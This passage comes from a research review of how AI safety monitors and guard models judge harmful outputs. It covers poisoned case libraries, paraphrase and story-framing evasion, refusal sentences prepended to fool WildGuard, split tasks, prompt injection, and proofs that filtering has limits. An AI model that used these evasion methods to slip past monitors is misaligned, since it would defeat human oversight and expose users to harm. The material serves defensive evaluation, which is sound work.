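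If user reports or automatic updates can add entries to the library, an attacker can also plant false ones. Choi and colleagues added false entries equal to 20% of Membrane's library, labelling safe requests as unsafe. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4% when the attacker could act only through the feedback process, and to 32.1% when the attacker could write entries directly. Giving less weight to entries that nobody had checked brought the rate back to 10.8%. False entries that labelled harmful requests as safe barely increased the number of harmful requests that got through.

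Storage is cheap. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that an archive of everything ChatGPT wrote would grow by about five terabytes a month. Searching it took 130 seconds on a laptop, far too slow for a live monitor, though they had not optimized the search. A library of selected cases is much smaller and faster to search.

The library's contents are a greater worry than its size. Users tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and responses repeat those details, so a leaked archive of every response could do serious harm. Even without a leak, anyone allowed to check texts against the archive could enter a guess about another person's conversation and see whether it matched. A library of violations contains fewer conversations, but they may be among the most sensitive, such as those about self-harm. Removing names and personal details before storage would reduce the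 risk, and most of those details shouldn't affect the monitor's verdict.

A library of harmful responses is also dangerous to keep. RAR's decoys don't need to contain working instructions, because they only have to resemble what a malicious user might ask, but Buonocore and Parimbelli still generated them with a model whose safety restrictions had been removed. A library for recognising harmful responses needs text that resembles those responses, and for weapons that could mean a searchable collection of the instructions the monitor is meant to block. An operator could store only the embeddings, which are harder to misuse, but reviewers could then no longer read the case behind a flag. General descriptions like Membrane's are a possible compromise for the most dangerous subjects, though they may match a disguised response less closely than a full example would.

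## Do trained monitors judge meaning or wording?

Most output monitors rely on a trained classifier alone, with no library of past cases. The best ones score well on tests made of plainly harmful text. These scores don't show whether a classifier has learned to judge meaning or wording, because harmful examples often share vocabulary and tone as well as meaning. Researchers can separate the two by rewording a text without changing its meaning and checking whether the classifier's verdict changes (a label flip).

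### Rewording responses

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models in this way. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write responses and reword each one several times. The same model then filtered out any rewordings it classified as changing the meaning. Each guard scored every text for safety from 0 to 1, with scores below 0.5 counted as "unsafe".

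The table groups the responses by the guard's score for the original wording and shows the share in each group for which at least one paraphrase flipped the label.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Unclear | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
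| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the middle column are unsurprising, since a small change in the score is enough to cross the threshold. The first column is more worrying, because between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe would have passed in some other wording. Hardly any confidently safe responses would have been rated unsafe if reworded. The guards seem to treat text as safe unless it contains particular words or phrases that suggest harm, and rewording can remove these.

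But the first column probably overstates the problem. A response counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so the figure rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, about 40% of responses with ten paraphrases would count as flipped. The column also seems to rest on few responses, because round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest a few dozen at most. A rate of 0.06%, by contrast, requires more than 1,500.

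Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, because one small model both wrote and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested the checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs it called equivalent, people had rated only 64% at 4 or higher. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then recognised fewer than 7% of the truly equivalent pairs. For example, the paper treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as paraphrases, although the second allows authorised people in. Llama Guard 3 gave the first a score of 0.21 and the second a score of 0.90.

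In a smaller test that avoids this weakness, people wrote and checked 15 to 18 ways of declining a request, and Llama Guard 3 8B gave each an average safety score above 0.95. After at least one request, however, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal, so the guard labelled a polite refusal unsafe. Flips therefore occur even when nobody would dispute the meaning, although the high averages suggest they are rare for refusals.

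### Why other tests find fewer flips

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) checked their rewritten texts more carefully. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each guard missed.

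| Guard model | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The test had only 50 harmful responses, and WildGuard's increase comes from five of them. Even so, presenting the content as a story made three of the four guards miss more, while lists made almost no difference. Llama Guard 3 missed about as many in every style, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18% on the stories.

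*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports still smaller effects for guards that watch AI agents. The researchers chose their main measure before running the experiment. They reworded English instructions in six ways and subtracted a placebo rate to account for verdicts that would have flipped anyway. After this correction, rewording raised the flip rate by at most 1.4 percentage points for any guard. Only one combination of guard and rewording lowered recall, by 1.3 points. Tone affected false positive rates more, with polite, wordy instructions lowering one guard's rate by 4.8 points and raising another's by 3.0.

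These results are easier to reconcile once we account for differences in how the studies counted successes and what material they used. The agent study averaged over paraphrases, whereas Pinneri and Louizos counted a response if a single paraphrase succeeded. The average better reflects what ordinary users will experience, since they phrase things one way and move on. Pinneri and Louizos's count better reflects what an attacker who can keep trying might achieve. ToxiGen consists largely of implied prejudice, where a small change of wording can decide whether a remark is offensive, while Eiras and colleagues used answers to openly harmful tasks. This difference in material may be why Llama Guard 3 did so badly in one test and so well in the other.

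### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to reduce the flips by training each guard to give all the paraphrases of a response the same score. This needs no human labels. The software picks a target score t for each set of paraphrases, based on the guard's own scores p₁ to pₙ, and adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

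Training the guards towards the average score across versions of a response made them lenient. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a harmful response the scores 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.98, where a higher score means safer. It is right about the first three, but the average is 0.51, so training towards the average would teach it to call all five safe. Training towards the median, 0.30, would teach it to call all five harmful, which is correct. But when most of the scores for a harmful response are high, the median is high too, and the guard would again learn to call every version safe.

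Training on either target slightly lowered the guards' accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human labels. The guards now rarely changed their verdict when a response was reworded, but some no longer gave any response a confidently unsafe score. A guard that labels everything safe never changes its verdict, so a low rate of changes alone is not evidence that a guard understands meaning.

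The researchers' solution chooses the target based on the shape of the distribution. It converts each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and compares the quartiles. If a few scores lie far above the rest, it sets the target at the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the example. If a few lie far below, it uses the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it uses the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe". The method assumes that the main cluster of scores is right, so if a guard misses most versions of a harmful response, the training will teach it to miss the others too.

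With this target, the flip rate, averaged over the three confidence groups, fell by between 45% and 81% depending on the guard. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the other. The two ShieldGemma guards became more consistent but were still right less than half the time.

The guards were then tested on paraphrases in styles that the training hadn't included: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell for all six guards. But flips among confidently safe responses rose for three of them, from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard 3, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. If the original verdicts were right, these flips are false alarms. Legal language is more common in real use than pirate talk because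 many users ask for contracts, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from it.

Recalibrating a guard's scores can't replace this training. The usual method divides the log-odds by a constant, which makes an overconfident guard's scores less extreme but leaves each one on the same side of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos saw fewer flips in some confidence groups after recalibration, but only because responses had moved between groups.

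### Harmful requests in milder words

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the effect of a request's wording. A monitor adds nothing by catching a request the model would refuse anyway, so Karne calculated recall separately for the requests the model answers.

The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models and two human annotators confirmed that the versions had the same intent. Google's Gemma 4 31B received every version eight times, and Karne counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

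Gemma's answers suggest that a request can still be harmful to answer when it is phrased indirectly. The model refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a milder one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

Karne set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The table shows what the monitors caught when the wording was indirect. The last three monitors read Gemma's internal activity instead of the text.

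| Monitor | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The monitors could recognise these subjects, since Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the 647 requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 99% when the wording was blunt. The monitors failed mainly on the versions that also got past the model, which suggests that the model and its monitors rely on the same signs of harm.

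If that is right, adding more monitors of the same kind won't help much, and Karne found little benefit from it. With false positives limited to 1% overall, the best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in milder words. Under the same limit, no pair of monitors did better when a flag from either one counted, and all seven together missed 184. Even with 10% false positives allowed, the text guards missed more than a third.

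To see what Qwen3Guard was responding to, Karne altered its internal activity. Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activity on blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference while the guard processed indirect ones. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, even though the text was unchanged. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so an impression of bluntness was nearly enough by itself to produce an "unsafe" verdict. Karne treats this as supporting evidence only, since it comes from one guard and one kind of intervention.

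An output monitor could still catch these cases, because a harmful answer contains the harmful material however politely the user asked for it. It is uncertain whether the monitor would do so, because a model may well answer a mild request in equally mild language, and Karne's recall figures don't cover responses.

### Monitors that read internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Probes need little extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. Some researchers also hope that a model's activations indicate that a request is harmful even when the model complies, in which case a probe could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

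Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this hope on 15 models and 38 monitors of this type. The monitors were nearly perfect on familiar material. The researchers then used 2,248 requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones containing violent words. They also used each model as a detector by counting its refusals as flags. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. For a fair comparison, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

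| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Weighted word counts | 24% |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard measures whether a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful or for harmless examples. It did no better than counting words when it used activations from the end of the request. The linear probe needed 2,000 examples of each class to match a classifier that used ordinary sentence embeddings and had no access to the model.

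Latent Guard caught nearly twice as much when it was moved to the last position before the reply, but by then the activations reflect what the model is about to do. Mishra and colleagues showed this using requests that one model refused and another didn't. If a monitor judges only the request, its score shouldn't depend on which model refused. On a scale where 0 means no dependence, the model's own probability of opening with a refusal came out at 0.45. Latent Guard's dependence was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Of all 38 monitors, only those that followed the model's decision clearly caught more than the model's own refusals did.

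A monitor that follows the model's decision is a poor check on the model, because it will tend to miss requests that the model is entirely willing to answer. Part of the gain may also come from the monitor recognising refusals that the researchers had counted as answers. They identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a sample of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

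The probes' one clear success was recognising that requests with alarming words were harmless. With 2,000 training examples per class, they did this much better than refusals or embeddings. But training had shifted the false alarms to harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its rules). At the threshold that made the success possible, the linear probe flagged 59% of these requests, while the model refused 4%.

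All of these monitors make their judgments before the model writes anything. Anthropic's first-stage classifier also reads the model's activations, but it keeps reading them during the response, so these results don't show how well that design handles rewording. They are still a reason to test it on reworded responses rather than assume that activations represent meaning.

### Styles that appear under only one label

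Karne's attempts to repair Qwen3Guard show how a classifier comes to depend on style. Karne trained each version on 450 of the harmful requests and on harmless ones. The table gives the results on requests not used in training, again with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts. The last column is for harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "How do I kill a frozen computer process?"

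| Training examples | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
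| The same, with harmless alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings almost closed the gap, but the guard now flagged about one in six harmless requests with indirect wording. The harmless training examples were ordinary prompts, so only harmful ones were deliberately indirect, and the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. When Karne rewrote the harmless examples in the same three ways, the false positive rate fell to 1.1% and recall stayed at 89%. Average recall on 24 outside tests was also 11 points higher than the original guard's.

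The false alarms in the last column have a similar cause. Words such as "kill" had appeared mainly in harmful training examples, so every version flagged more harmless questions containing them than the original guard had. Training for the final version added harmless requests with such words, in all three wordings, and a penalty for moving a harmless text's score away from the original guard's score. These changes halved the false alarms, but the share of harmful requests using persuasion that the guard caught fell from 36% to 23%.

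A more obvious remedy, training on safe requests that resemble harmful ones, made recall worse. Developers often use such "hard negatives" to reduce false alarms, and OR-Bench is a public collection of them. When Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench requests to the training data for the version trained on the original wordings, recall on the answered indirect requests fell from 42% to under 4%. Many OR-Bench requests are indirect and close to harmful subjects, and all are labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat the whole style as safe.

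Karne concludes from these failures that any style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut, whichever label it is. One version of the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of unsafe content, and another learned to treat it as a sign of safe content.

The same thing happens with responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". This labeling is understandable, since developers usually collect harmless responses from models that refuse and harmful ones from models that don't. But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions, and WildGuard was never trained on one that did.

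To test whether this mattered, the researchers added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses and changed nothing else. They tried three such sentences, and three neutral ones for comparison. The table shows the share of harmful responses for which at least one added sentence changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Refusals in its training data | Refusal added | Neutral sentence added |
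|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | All labelled harmless | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Over 99% labelled harmless | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Over 99% labelled harmless | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Alongside many other safe replies | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Alongside many other safe replies | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught only 67% of the unaltered responses, so the added sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis 2.0, whose developers had added 5,200 safe responses that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject. Because safe responses took so many forms, refusal wording was a less complete guide to the label. The results in the table are consistent with the training data making the difference, but they don't prove it, because the guards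 also differ in other ways.

Feng and colleagues also found a way to weaken the shortcut without retraining the whole guard. They gave the guard's internal components on-off switches and trained only the switches, so that the components left on would reproduce the guard's correct verdicts and those switched off would reproduce its mistakes. Removing the switched-off components, which made up less than 9% of the components in any guard, cut the average flip rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy on unaltered responses hardly changed. The method needs examples of the mistake, so it can repair only a shortcut that someone has already noticed.

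Refusals are probably not the only feature that can mislead a monitor. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) lists apologies, citations and offers to help with something else as features that tend to accompany safe responses and might sway a language model acting as judge. Relying on such features can also cause false alarms. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, reports that the model flagged requests with a typical jailbreak opening even when the rest was harmless.

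### Giving harmless examples the same disguises

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard for requests whose training data was designed around this problem. Translating only harmful examples had made the guard more likely to flag foreign scripts, so the developers applied each disguise to both harmful and harmless examples. The disguises include more than 60 ways of framing a request, such as role play or a claim of authority, as well as changes of encoding and layout.

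Each narrow type of harmful request also has a harmless twin that keeps the subject and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. A twin might ask about the law on a dangerous substance, its history, or how investigators detect it. The developers wrote twins for every type because a guard could still rely on keywords for any type without one. They also kept each request, its twin, and all their variants in the same part of the data. If one twin were in the training set and the other in the test set, the guard could score well by remembering the topic.

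Nearly half of HaloGuard's 1.26 million training examples are harmless texts close to a forbidden subject, and another 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The developers separate the two groups because they prevent different errors. The first keeps HaloGuard from flagging a safety lesson about chemicals, and the second keeps it from flagging an everyday request in an odd format. HaloGuard does well on standard tests, but its scores reflect all these choices together, so they don't show how much the matched disguises contributed.

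*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) isolates the effect better. Prompt injection means planting instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent will follow them. The researchers trained the same simple classifier with and without matched harmless examples, which included copies of the agent's input with the injection removed and harmless requests in the same position and format as the attacks. In one of two test settings, adding these examples reduced the share of harmless look-alikes that the classifier flagged from 95% to 11%, and it still caught 96% of plain-text attacks. In the other, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 81% to 10%, but the share of plain-text attacks caught also fell, from 89% to 58%. One possible reason for the lower detection rate is that the researchers had built the matched examples around attacks with special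 formatting.

The equivalent for an output monitor would be to put harmful and harmless responses through the same rewording, translation and changes of genre, much as PAN's organisers included innocent paragraphs that a model had reworded. A story about a poisoning needs an equally literary counterpart that contains no harmful information, and a harmful list of steps needs a harmless list from the same field. This is harder for responses than for requests, because responses are longer and the harmful part may be a single paragraph. A rewriting model may also drop that paragraph, so someone has to check that the rewritten response still matches its label.

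Developers can look for one-sided styles before training by counting how often each style appears under each label. Feng and colleagues found the problem in WildGuardMix by counting refusals this way, and the same count would work for stories, legal language, apologies or any other style that software can recognise. This check will miss any style that nobody thinks to count, which is another reason to keep some disguises out of the training data and use them for testing.

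## Which harmful outputs give a similarity method nothing to match?

A good enough detector can find content that has been reworded, translated or restyled, because the content is still in the text. There is much less to find when a plagiarist takes just an idea, or when a harmful response is new, looks innocent without the request that prompted it, or supplies one piece of something that is harmful only as a whole.

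### Stolen ideas

Suppose a historian writes a book arguing that a port declined because its river silted up, when everyone else blames the plague. A second writer reads the book and publishes the same argument without credit, using different documents and a different order. The two texts may share no sentence, citation or sequence of steps, only the claim, which someone who had never read the book could also have reached.

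Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for this kind of copying in research written by language models. They told 13 experts to search 50 AI-written proposals and papers for uncredited sources. The top score meant that every part of the method corresponded to something in one or two earlier papers, and the next score meant that much of it came from two or three. The researchers then asked the earlier papers' authors to check the claims, and those authors confirmed them for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Another six documents received high scores that nobody could verify. Experts who are told to expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and the earlier papers' authors did lower four scores by two points or more, but the 24% takes this into account.

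One of the confirmed proposals used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched the paper's part by part. Reviewers in a previous study missed the resemblance, probably because their task was to judge novelty and feasibility.

To test automatic detection, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 papers into disguised research proposals. The table shows how many of these proposals two language models recognised as plagiarised.

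| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism service, and OpenScholar, which searches embeddings from 45 million papers, detected plagiarism in none of the 36 proposals they checked. The test set apparently contained no original proposals, so the figures measure recall and don't show how often original work would be wrongly flagged.

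Most of the loss comes from source retrieval. Keyword search did well at PAN 2026 because technical terms often survived the rewriting, but a copyist who renames the terms removes that clue. Even when the source is found, someone has to decide how much borrowing is too much. The experts gave about a third of the documents the middle score, which meant decent similarity to existing methods but no exact correspondence. A similarity threshold can't settle whether such a document is plagiarism or ordinary influence.

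PAN's organisers expect this problem to grow. After the 2025 competition, Greiner-Petter and colleagues wrote that fewer cases would involve passages that match a source, and that detectors would have to compare structure, ideas and chains of reasoning. A chain of reasoning is a set of claims and the support links between them. In the historian's case, it might run from larger ships and a shallower harbour to merchants moving elsewhere. A detector would have to extract such chains from millions of texts and recognise each claim when it is reworded. The 2026 competition didn't test this ability directly, because it scored only whether systems found the right sources.

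### Harm with no precedent

An output monitor has to recognise forbidden content, though it doesn't have to prove copying. If a response describes a new kind of fraud, it won't closely match any case in a library of known examples. Neither will a harmless response on an unfamiliar subject, so low similarity is not evidence of safety. Plagiarism detectors miss ghostwritten essays for similar reasons. The source was never published, and the style is consistent because one person wrote the whole essay.

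A guard model can judge a response without a prior example if its policy covers the case. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know every harmful purpose in advance. Any written policy is therefore incomplete, and benchmark scores probably overstate real protection.

Their results show that a monitor can do badly on threats it wasn't designed for. They built about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, an email or web page contains a planted instruction (prompt injection). One monitor read the whole conversation and rated the combined intent of the tasks. On split tasks its AUC was 0.96, meaning that it scored a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time. On prompt injection its AUC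 was 0.52, which is close to guessing. The harmless conversations in the prompt injection set contained the same planted instructions, but the agent ignored them, so the presence of alarming text didn't show whether the agent had acted on it.

When Pramod and colleagues told the monitor to rate only the agent's actions, its AUC rose to 0.985 on prompt injection and fell by just 0.008 on split tasks. Defining harm by what an agent does seems to generalise better than defining it by what the conversation contains. But the researchers knew about both threats when they wrote the instructions, so the results don't show how well this definition works on an unforeseen threat.

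### Responses that depend on the request

"Yes, twice a day is fine" is good advice about brushing teeth but dangerous advice about a drug that patients should take once a week. The two responses are identical, so a monitor that reads only the response must give them the same score, even with a better embedding or a larger library.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had this weakness because they judged the request and the response separately. The single classifier that replaced them checks the request, then keeps checking the response as it is generated, along with the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing request classifier could do this without special training.

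The change halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities, and it seems to have made the worst ones harder to find. These were single methods that drew fairly detailed answers to all eight test questions. The attackers found four in the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one in the newer system, after 100 hours, though one success is too few for a reliable estimate. Showing the classifier the request may not explain the whole improvement, because the newer system also used a larger model to check responses.

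An alarming request can also mislead a monitor into flagging the response whatever it contains. Pramod and colleagues tested this by copying harmful conversations up to a point, then having the agent refuse. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that were supposed to rate its actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. The thresholds were meant to flag no more than 10% of harmless conversations. The monitor that judged the conversation as a whole typically gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10.

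Developers can reduce such errors by including harmless replies to alarming requests in the training data. These replies need to vary, because training on harmless refusals apparently led WildGuard to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a reply is harmless.

### Implied harm in dialogue

A reply to someone in distress can be warm and polite and still encourage them to abandon treatment. No phrase stands out, and the same words might suit a different person. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for this kind of implied harm and compares it with existing guards on two test sets. DiaSafety contains conversations whose safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice contains unsafe advice that may sound reasonable. The table gives the AUCs.

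| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Gemma 4 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| AERIC, reading Qwen3 8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.490 | 0.371 |

ShieldGemma was no better than guessing on DiaSafety, and it tended to rate harmful advice as safer than harmless advice. AERIC came first on both sets, but its lead on DiaSafety was small enough that the margins of error overlap. Even in its best result there, AERIC ranked the harmless conversation as more dangerous than the harmful one in over a quarter of pairs.

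AERIC uses a model's activations to calculate three scores for each token. "Hazard" estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. "Support" looks for signs of a safe, calming or suitably cautious reply. "Drift" measures how far the activations have moved away from those for the request, in a direction that separates harmful from harmless replies to the same request. The monitor combines them, with α and β as fixed weights:

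score = hazard − α × support + β × drift

It then averages the score over recent tokens.

In tests with parts of the formula removed, hazard alone scored 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding support, which recognises good advice, raised the score to 0.843, and adding drift, which compares the reply with its request, raised it to 0.858. Drift added only about 0.015 on each test set, although it is the part of the design that deals most directly with context. The training data consisted mainly of explicit harm, so the monitor might learn more from examples of implied harm.

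### Harm spread over several responses

Some plagiarists assemble an essay from many sources, taking a sentence or two from each. Each match may be too short to report, but a detector can add them up because they are all in one essay. When harmful content is split across several responses that are each acceptable on their own, only the user is certain to have all the pieces. A monitor can examine them together if they belong to the same conversation.

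The table shows how four monitors did on Pramod and colleagues' split tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the judge. Each of the last two columns uses the threshold that gave the best result for that column while falsely flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
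| The whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in the light of the conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations picked out by a first model | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the conversation clearly helps. Given the first monitor's 78%, though, many of the pieces were probably recognisably harmful on their own, so the test may understate how much context helps when every piece is innocent. One Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, so real conversations may be less uniform.

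A flag came at the right time if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Nearly all the others came too early, often during preparation. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. An early flag could prevent harm, but it blocks a user before the agent has done anything wrong, and a reviewer may find little to justify it. The 17% in the second row looks worse than it is, because that monitor often flagged the user's message immediately before the harmful step.

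Showing a monitor more history isn't always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several sets of code changes. The only monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs, while those that were just given more history missed it.

If the pieces are in separate conversations, the operator has to monitor the account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes stateful defences, which keep a record of a user's past requests and responses and block the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. These defences fail if the pieces go to different accounts that the operator can't link. A monitor will also exaggerate the danger if it treats related questions as independent warnings, since a chemistry student may ask ten of them for one innocent reason.

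### How much several responses can reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a mathematical account of how small disclosures add up. They measure a leak by the change in someone's confidence in a forbidden answer:

leak = p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁)

Here p₁ is the person's confidence before the responses, p₂ is their confidence afterwards, and the logarithm is natural. Someone choosing blindly among four answers starts at 25% confidence. A response that raises it to 40% leaks 0.40 × log(1.6) = 0.19, and one that raises it to 90% leaks 1.15.

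Suppose a monitor limits each response to leaking at most ε on average. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k responses together then leak at most kε plus an amount that depends on how the responses are related. If that extra amount is zero, twenty responses with a limit of 0.05 each could leak 1.0 in total, enough to raise the person's confidence from 25% to about 83%. To keep the total at 0.05, the monitor would have to limit each response to 0.0025.

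One defence that meets such a limit randomly replaces responses with empty ones. It lets the real response through with probability ε divided by the largest leak that any single response could cause. If that largest leak is 1, a limit of ε = 0.0025 lets through only one response in 400, and honest users lose the other 399 too. The researchers also prove that any defence with this guarantee can remain very useful only if honest users want to know different things from attackers, or if the responses lead attackers towards permitted conclusions.

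The guarantee requires such a large sacrifice because it covers the most revealing question and the best-prepared attacker. A practical monitor can do without the guarantee and intervene only when evidence of misuse has built up.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Other proofs concern whether a filter can judge meaning at all. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is of a forbidden kind. No monitor can therefore correctly classify all the code a model might write. As the researchers acknowledge, the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. It also doesn't rule out a monitor that correctly classifies nearly all the programs it checks.

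Their second proof applies to text of limited length and makes three assumptions:

- The model can transform its output by any reversible rule the user specifies.
- The user may know a rule that the monitor doesn't.
- A disguised text is as forbidden as the original if the user can reverse the disguise.

For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A monitor that sees only the permitted text can't rule out that it is the forbidden one in disguise. This is true of every permitted text, so the monitor must either block everything or accept that any forbidden content could get through.

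This proves that a monitor cannot be certain, but it can still be useful by judging what is likely. Almost no weather reports are coded messages, for example, even though any of them could be. The first assumption is also hard to meet, because models make mistakes when they apply complicated rules, although tools that run code can remove many of those mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues say that the proof does not apply to monitors that read the request as well as the response, because the request may reveal the rule. This is another argument for Anthropic's change of design.

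A monitor that reads the request can still miss harm assembled from acceptable pieces. In principle, a person could build any forbidden text from permitted parts, even single letters, but someone who knows how to arrange the letters already has the text and gains nothing from the model. The practical danger comes from larger pieces that contain knowledge the person lacks.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that holds even for filters that read both the request and the response. They assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. They show that for any language model, there could be a second, about equally fast model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs.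 The second model hides a puzzle in its random choices of words, and the harm depends on the solution.

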